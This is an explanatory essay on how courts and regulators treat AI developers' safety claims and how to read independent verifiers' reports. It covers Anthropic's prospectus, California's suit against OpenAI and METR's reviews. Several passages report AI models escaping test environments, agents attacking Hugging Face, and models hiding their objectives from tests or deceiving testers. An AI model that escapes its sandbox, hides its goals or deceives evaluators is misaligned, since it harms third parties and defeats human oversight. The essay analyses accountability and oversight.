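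Investors who bring a private fraud suit then have to show that the speaker was more than careless. They need facts that make intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness, at least as likely as an innocent explanation, and they usually need those facts before they can demand any of the company's documents. This is a serious obstacle in AI, where much of the evidence is in test logs that only the company can read. The SEC has an easier task because it can demand documents first and can bring some cases for negligence alone.

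In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The case concerned Macquarie Infrastructure, a company that stored fuel oil and had not told investors that a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened its business. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth, while one who doesn't mention it at all makes a pure omission. A developer that has never described how it monitors dangerous tests therefore doesn't break the rule by keeping quiet when the monitoring fails. If it has told investors that it monitors every test, it may have to tell them that nobody looks at the results for weeks.

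Finally, investors must have relied on the statement, though they don't each have to prove that they read it. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that a false statement affected the price and that buyers relied on the price. The company can try to show that the statement did not affect the price. Goldman Sachs succeeded in 2023, when an appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over the bank's general assurances about managing conflicts of interest. Its shares had fallen on news of specific misconduct, and the court found the link between that news and such general assurances too weak.

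### Warnings and safe harbours

In 1995, Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans for future products and operations. Many promises in a safety framework could therefore qualify. Investors cannot win a private suit over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. In several federal circuits, including the one that covers California, those warnings protect even a statement that the speaker knew was false. Without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

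This safe harbour does not cover statements about present or past facts. It also does not apply to cases that the SEC brings, to claims under state consumer law, or to initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time.

A company in that position can still rely on an older rule developed by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Under this rule, a forecast may not be misleading if it comes with a specific warning, because a reasonable reader will consider both. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine in ruling against people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The sellers had said they believed the casino could pay its debts, but they had also explained in detail why it might not.

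Warning that something could happen does not excuse a company for failing to disclose that it already has. One judge compared such a warning to telling a fellow hiker that there might be a ditch ahead when the Grand Canyon is one foot away. Facebook warned investors that someone could misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew by then that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning.

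The strictest rules apply to the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the company is liable for a material error even if the error was innocent, and buyers usually don't have to show that they relied on the document. The company is also liable for leaving out a required fact, so the rule from the Macquarie case gives much less protection here. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence.

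### One promise in three wordings

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer has published four risk reports, and outside experts reviewed three of them. Last week the company cancelled the experts' contract to save money, and it doesn't plan to replace them. It now tells investors one of three things.

| Test | "Outside experts review every risk report" | "Outside experts will review our next risk report" | "We aim to have outside experts review our risk reports" |
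|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or forecast | Fact, and false | Promise; false because the company has no plan to keep it | Intention; false only if the company has given up the aim |
| Material | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, because it is so vague |
| Knowledge | The company's own files show the missing review | Investors must link the speaker to the cancelled contract | Investors must show that the speaker no longer had the aim |
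| Omission | The missing review | The cancelled contract | The cancelled contract, which is the investors' best argument |
| Reliance | News of the missing review could move the price | News of the cancellation could move the price | The company can argue that nobody paid for a mere aim |
| Could warnings protect it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The safest statement for a company is the one that gives investors the least information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, says that the company will "aim to subject Risk Reports to review" by independent outsiders. If no review took place, an investor could fairly say that Anthropic had missed its aim, but would have great difficulty proving that Anthropic had never intended to get the reports reviewed.

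In an initial public offering, the company would lose the statutory safe harbour for all three statements, and investors suing under Section 11 would not have to prove knowledge or reliance. The second statement would then be much riskier, but a vague aim would still not count as a firm promise.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can now apply the stricter rules to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed publicly on 26 October. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported selling a total of 1.127 billion shares. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, nearly four times as much as all ICOs of 2017 and early 2018.

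A court would judge the registration statement as it stood on 18 November, so a checker needs the final prospectus as well as the October draft. The SEC does not vouch for either, as Anthropic states on the cover. A buyer who paid $83 and sold at $60 before suing could claim up to $23 a share for a material error. Anthropic could reduce the claim by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a market-wide drop.

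Some of Anthropic's statements about safety would be almost impossible to prove false, such as its description of its legal form as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It makes a more definite claim when it says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority" to choose the directors who will form a majority of the board. But "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

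Most of the safety material in Anthropic's IPO filing is in the risk factors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of them out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts them at about 30% of the filing. They would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

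The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures gives it little protection by itself. A warning has to address the particular risk that later causes the loss, and it can't excuse a false statement about something that has already happened, so tense matters a great deal. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". If it had written only that someone might get around them, it would have risked the kind of suit Facebook faced.

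The most informative passages describe events. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next main model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Anthropic also disclosed that four models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. It said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. Investors could compare each of these statements with records if they got to court.

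*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes warnings that are less precise but still useful. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This matters for its safety framework because a promise to act on test results is worth less if the tests are getting less reliable.

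Anthropic is vaguer about how likely a catastrophe is. It tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, puts it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to City AM. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger a good deal in the filing. An investor would still struggle to call the passage misleading, since Amodei and Hubinger gave their figures in public and share buyers could have taken them into account.

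Investors can also wrongly infer a misstatement from later events. Anthropic announced its pause in releasing new advanced models twelve days after the registration took effect. The pause could help an investor's case only if, by 18 November, Anthropic had already decided on it or knew of the problems that led to it. The short gap doesn't prove either. According to Almazora, Anthropic had also warned investors that further pauses like its earlier one could delay revenue.

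The warnings both protect the company and inform the reader, but unevenly. Most protect it against suits over forecasts and contain little that a general article about AI would not. The short accounts of past failures are more useful than all the rest combined, and strict liability probably helped to bring them out, since Almazora describes the test failures as previously undisclosed. Chakravorti also complains that Anthropic counts harms to other people mainly as possible costs to its shareholders, and suggests a separate "Public Risk Statement" about everyone else. Under Section 11, a buyer of Anthropic's shares may get compensation if the prospectus was wrong, but someone injured by one of its models gets nothing.

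Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the statutory safe harbour for new forecasts. If it describes a future safeguard more confidently in its next quarterly report than it did in the prospectus, the reason may be the added legal protection rather than an improvement in the safeguard.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can use consumer law against a developer that has no listed shares, because the test is whether the company misled the public. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days.

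California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had suitable safeguards, and that this was misleading. The table summarises the main assurances as the complaint describes them. The last column lists evidence that could help a court decide whether they were misleading.

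| Alleged assurance | What the state alleges | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment | Records of who saw the signs, and when |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Monitoring alerts from July |
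| Its test environments were secure enough to prevent real damage | It kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were insufficient | Internal assessments that predate the assurance |

None of this is proven. The state will need the exact wording and date of each assurance, because monitoring that failed in July 2026 may have worked when OpenAI described it a year earlier. "Robust" is vague enough that OpenAI could call it puffery. "Constant oversight" is much more definite, if those were OpenAI's words and not the state's paraphrase.

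Bonta relies on two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The other statute lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. That claim doesn't depend on a false statement, so Bonta could lose on deception and still win on nuisance, much as the SEC won its registration cases without proving a white paper false. But applying nuisance law to the testing of AI models is largely new, and a judge may not accept it.

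In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. That disclosure was a misleading half-truth if OpenAI gave 27 as the total when it knew of more than 80, but it may not have been if OpenAI called them examples or found the others later. A court would also need to check that both figures use the same definition of losing control.

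OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that someone had gained access to five customer datasets. Both statements can be true, since by "customer" OpenAI presumably meant its own customers. But a reader could have wrongly taken OpenAI's statement to mean that no company's customer data was affected, and a court would ask how likely that reading was.

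An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and accuses it of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

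The other labs' difficulties may help OpenAI show that its conduct was not unusually careless, but they don't make an assurance about its own monitoring true. Its later improvements are relevant to what a court should order now, but they cannot change whether the public was misled in the spring.

OpenAI could also argue that its safety statements were part of a public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after an activist sued it over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that Nike's factual claims about its own operations were commercial speech, so the Unfair Competition Law could apply to them. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, and no court decided whether its claims were true. The precedent helps California, because statements about how OpenAI runs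 its own tests are also factual claims about its operations.

Bonta wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices, make OpenAI return any money it gained from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it counted each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. Such large counts are possible in principle, as California's courts counted many individual communications in a case where Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic implants.

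The suit was at its earliest stage in early December, and no judge had ruled on the allegations. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and issued a subpoena on the 30th. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or ask the judge to dismiss it.

Florida had already brought a broader consumer case in June, under its own ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe and of playing down dangerous errors, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If the state succeeds in that, executives will have a stronger reason to check safety statements before making them, since a fine on the company costs them little.

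### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The state doesn't have to connect the statement to a sale of shares or subscriptions.

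The ban in California's SB 53 on false statements about managing catastrophic risk covers more than the framework the law requires. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A false statement that appeared only in the voluntary policy could still be unlawful.

The exception covers a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely says that staff monitor every dangerous test, without having asked anyone, has acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably.

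The exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if the disputed rule was part of a framework with legal force and The Midas Project read it correctly, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would be no defence to breaking it. OpenAI would have a better defence to a charge of misleading the public, since it disclosed the ambiguity and the limits of its monitoring, but a judge might still find its reading of the rule unreasonable.

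As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have enforced the ban on false statements. Bonta did not list SB 53 among the statutes on the first page of the OpenAI complaint, though the Unfair Competition Law lets him rely on breaches of other laws. He may have preferred the older statute because it has no good-faith exception and its penalties can total far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Until someone brings a case, developers can only guess how much checking a "reasonable" statement requires.

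### What agencies have managed to prove

The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, have brought a series of cases over exaggerated AI claims. The table lists five. The companies settled in all but the Nate case, which usually means they neither admitted nor denied the agency's findings.

| Company | Claim | What the agency alleged or found | Result |
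|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
| Nate, a shopping app (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors did almost all the work by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |
| DoNotPay, a legal service (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 payment |
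| Evolv, a maker of security scanners (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado, a seller of AI-detection software (FTC, 2025) | 98% accuracy | 53% in one test | Ban on claims without evidence |

Each claim was about what a product did at the time, and investigators could check it by counting contractors, asking for test results or running a test. None of these cases depended on a promise about a future product. The same was true of the fraud case against Centra Tech.

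The DoNotPay case is the most useful for safety claims. Under the FTC's rules, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertises safeguards to stop its model from helping with biological weapons could therefore break the law by not testing them first, even if they work. The investigator would only have to ask for the test results that existed on the day of the claim, and would not need to build a better test than the developer's.

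A mining case offers a closer parallel to a safety framework. After a dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC accused its owner, Vale, of misleading investors about safety. Vale's sustainability reports had told them that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale knew this dam fell short of international standards and had obtained its certificates dishonestly. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. The case shows that a company can be liable for what it says in a voluntary safety document, but the SEC could point to a specific claim about existing dams, and it acted only after the deaths.

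CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC is investigating frontier developers. The agency had demanded information from both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, according to Washenko (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Almazora reports that the demand to Anthropic covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone. If the earlier cases are a guide, the FTC will have the most success challenging statements about tests and safeguards that the companies said they already had.

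### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be sued over a precise promise but not over a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. Nike's case suggests this worry is justified. After the 2002 ruling, the company stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report for a time, although no court had found its statements false. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that listed companies also provided less information after investors sued them over their disclosures.

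AI developers are aware of the risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti). It also expects its positions on safety to attract political attacks, but says it will continue its advocacy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

One reply is that readers lose little when a company withdraws a promise it was never going to keep. If a lawyer changes "we will" to "we aim to", the new wording may describe the company's intentions more accurately. Liability can also help an honest developer stand out, because a promise is more convincing when the developer could be penalized for making it falsely. Anthropic made a related argument when it endorsed SB 53, supporting monetary penalties for developers that break the commitments in their frameworks.

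This reply works for empty promises, but some developers sincerely intend to do something difficult and may fail. Congress created the 1995 safe harbour for such cases. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies published more forecasts afterwards, with no sign that the forecasts became less accurate. Lawmakers can therefore encourage companies to publish plans by protecting honest forecasts while keeping strict liability for statements about what a company has already done. They can also require companies to address certain topics, as SB 53 does.

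The greater danger is that companies will admit less. After the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a lawyer might advise the next developer to say nothing about the limits of its monitoring. A law could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own lapse within, say, 30 days, and raise it for one that hides a lapse until someone else discovers it. Nike gives some reason for optimism, because in 2005 it began reporting again, with a list of more than 700 factories that outsiders could inspect.

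## Choosing an independent verifier and reading its report

Nike's factory list was useful because outsiders could visit the factories. Outsiders can't read an AI developer's test logs without its permission, so buyers, journalists and most regulators depend on the few people who are given access. An independent verifier is an outside body that checks whether a developer's statements are true and reports its findings. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give several verifiers access, on quite different terms.

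### What raters and code auditors did for token buyers

Plenty of outsiders gave opinions on ICOs. Experts on ICObench, for example, scored each offering's team, vision and product. But the rating sites seldom looked at the code.

Some raters took money from the issuers they rated. ICO Rating, a Russian company, published research and ratings without disclosing that issuers had paid for them, and in August 2019 it agreed to pay about $269,000 to settle with the SEC. Ratings could also be biased without payment. In *ICO Analysts*, Barth, Laturnus and colleagues studied freelance experts, many of whom had ties to offerings of their own. They found signs that experts and issuers' teams returned each other's favourable ratings. Offerings that relied heavily on such ratings were more likely to fail to raise money.

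Issuers also hired specialist firms to audit their smart contracts. These auditors mainly looked for flaws that a thief could exploit, which buyers had good reason to care about. In July 2017 hackers used a flaw in a popular wallet program to take about 153,000 Ether, then worth around $30 million, from three projects. But a contract that lets founders sell their tokens on the first day can pass a security audit even if the white paper promises a two-year wait, because a missing lock on those tokens isn't a security flaw. Buyers therefore had to ask whether the auditor had compared the code with the white paper.

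Buyers of AI services also have to ask what a certificate covers. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't show that any model is below one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

Outside scrutiny seems to have affected how buyers treated an issuer's statements. In *The Role of Disclosure and Information Intermediaries in an Unregulated Capital Market* (2022), Bourveau, De George, Ellahie and Macciocchi studied ICOs from around the world and found that voluntary disclosure helped issuers raise money mainly when something made it credible, such as scrutiny by outside intermediaries. This is an association, and better projects may have attracted more scrutiny. It also concerns what buyers believed, not whether issuers later kept their promises.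 Since expert ratings had so little to do with what white papers contained, a reviewer could apparently make a document more convincing without checking it.

### Six questions about a verifier

The table turns these problems into questions for anyone who wants to rely on an AI verifier.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Someone other than the developer | The developer pays and decides whether to renew |
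| Who picks the scope? | The verifier, or a published standard | The developer picks both the systems and the questions |
| What can the verifier see? | Models, internal records and any employee willing to talk | Documents the developer wrote for the purpose |
| Can it publish without consent? | Yes, after a fixed time for comments | The developer can block the report |
| What can the developer redact? | Named categories, with every cut marked | Anything, without a trace |
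| Does it return after changes? | Yes, on a schedule and after major changes | It visits once, before a release |

A report can still be useful if the developer paid for it. Listed companies pay their own auditors, but those auditors must follow legal rules on independence and can be punished for breaking them. An AI verifier usually works without such rules, so a reader needs to know how much of the verifier's income comes from the developer and whether a harsh report could end the contract.

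Control over what the verifier examines can matter more than money. Suppose a developer has done ten training runs, and one produced a model that deceives its testers. If the developer chooses three runs for the verifier to examine, it can leave that one out. A verifier that picks three at random has a 30% chance of including it. If the verifier can first read the monitoring records for all ten, it will probably know which run to examine.

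### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The pledge was unusually broad. The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained.

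Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees now work at the company using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material, but it cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

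Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR and Goodfire.

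| Verifier | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including the company's own risk reports | "Employee-like"; six people on site | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
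| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; six people for four months | As above, plus a rule on what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; six weeks from early December | As above, plus no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
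| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work within OpenAI | As above; the reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo Research hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees tell an assessor what it has missed.

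OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A company has reasons to start small when it lets outsiders near its most valuable secrets. But Altman did not mention a pilot in his promise, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI announced the programme without mentioning that promise.

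Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Under the rule on employees' remarks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents one person's misunderstanding from appearing as a finding, but it also means that a true account might reach readers only as a note that OpenAI would not confirm something.

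Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased, so the public might learn nothing from this pilot about a model of that kind. The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. A list of refusals is worth reading first because it shows what the developer didn't want examined.

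As described, the four assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI would notice that behavior, but not whether OpenAI kept the promises in its Preparedness Framework. No assessor has the job of checking, for example, whether OpenAI halted development of Astra in August. Amodei's pledge does cover commitments, so METR could in principle examine whether Anthropic observed its 14-day wait.

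Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and office space. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it names is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its Claude models to business customers, so a reader could fairly ask how Accenture meets that test. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence that it values its independence. Its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should treat them as research help rather than an audit.

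Government institutes avoid the payment problem because taxpayers fund them. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have both tested models before release. They can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would not have. However, they generally work by agreement with the developer, and neither can block a release because of poor results. A developer's system card may only summarize an institute's findings, so a reader should look for the institute's own report. Testing also carries risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK institute reported from its own testing of the model Claude Mythos 5.

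Companies are hard to compare under most of these agreements because each verifier asks different questions under different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to a common test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot, which covered one month and assessed the risk that AI agents working inside each company would act against it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning.

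### How to read METR's October review

Someone could cite METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to defend the company or to attack it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the risk report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of that estimate.

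The terms of a review are worth reading first. METR's reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. METR published it on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access for six people on site, but had agreed to do the work earlier, so the review doesn't reflect an employee's view of the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented on a draft.

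A reader can separate three findings that a verifier might report: the developer's claim is true, the developer's evidence supports the claim, and the developer followed its own process. Suppose a developer's policy requires 1,000 attacks on a filter before release, but the developer runs only 100 and announces that the filter stops at least 95% of attacks. The claim may be true, because the filter may actually stop 97%. But 100 attacks are weak evidence for it, and the developer broke its policy. A headline saying that an auditor "confirmed" the figure would leave out both the weak evidence and the broken policy.

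Jurkovic and colleagues gave the claim a qualified yes, and their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A conclusion based on limited abilities gets weaker each time the company trains a better model, so a buyer choosing a model in December cannot rely on it without asking what has changed since July.

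On the evidence, METR's answer was close to no. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is serious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A good method might report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 10% of the time when it is high. A report of "low" would then reduce the reader's 10% to about 1%. But if the method also reported "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the same report would reduce the 10% only to about 9%, and the reader would learn almost nothing. The example shows how METR could share Anthropic's conclusion without basing it on Anthropic's evidence.

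METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

The review provides little evidence of whether Anthropic followed its process, because the reviewers worked from a document. They could judge Anthropic's description of its safeguards but did not inspect the safeguards themselves. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report that a filter related to chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. Reading the company's previous reports carefully would not have revealed that gap, but inspecting the filter might have.

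In its October review, METR thought the risk in July was probably low, mostly because the models weren't capable enough, but it did not think Anthropic had shown that the risk was low.

### What changed between METR's reviews

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment, in its February risk report, of the danger of models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, without later evidence that included METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

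Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Keeping the original review matters because if a developer fixes its report before anyone sees the criticism, readers get a better report but lose the evidence of how carefully the developer had worked.

METR had also complained in May that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. In the autumn it investigated that possibility with much deeper access. On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The threshold finding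 matters more for checking whether Anthropic kept its promises, because the company's duties may depend on whether the threshold has been crossed.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what readers lost when METR got deeper access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had left things out, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

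The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published uncut, while the later study, written with far better access, had large gaps. The earlier reviewers had less to redact because they knew fewer secrets. A verifier's right to publish is separate from its freedom to show evidence, and a reader should ask about both. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence in the November study could be read in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

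### What the law requires an auditor to check

Illinois will require audits from January 2028 that check a company against its own standards, so they will mainly show whether it followed its process. They would still be useful when a company publishes a strong framework and ignores it, which is roughly what The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

California and New York do not require an audit. A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A developer must still describe its use of outside assessors, but it can comply by stating that it used none.

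The European code of practice goes further on testing than the American laws. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched early enough but found no one qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it leaves the public without outside testing when experts are scarce. A checker can ask for the date and wording of the developer's search.

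The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This arrangement does better than any of the voluntary agreements on most of the six questions. The Commission chooses the scope, can demand access and can return. However, the public may see less of the result.

### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe anything from a week with a developer's documents to a year inside its offices. Accountants deal with this by offering different levels of assurance. After a limited review, they report that they found no sign of a serious error. A full audit involves enough work for them to state an opinion that the accounts are fair.

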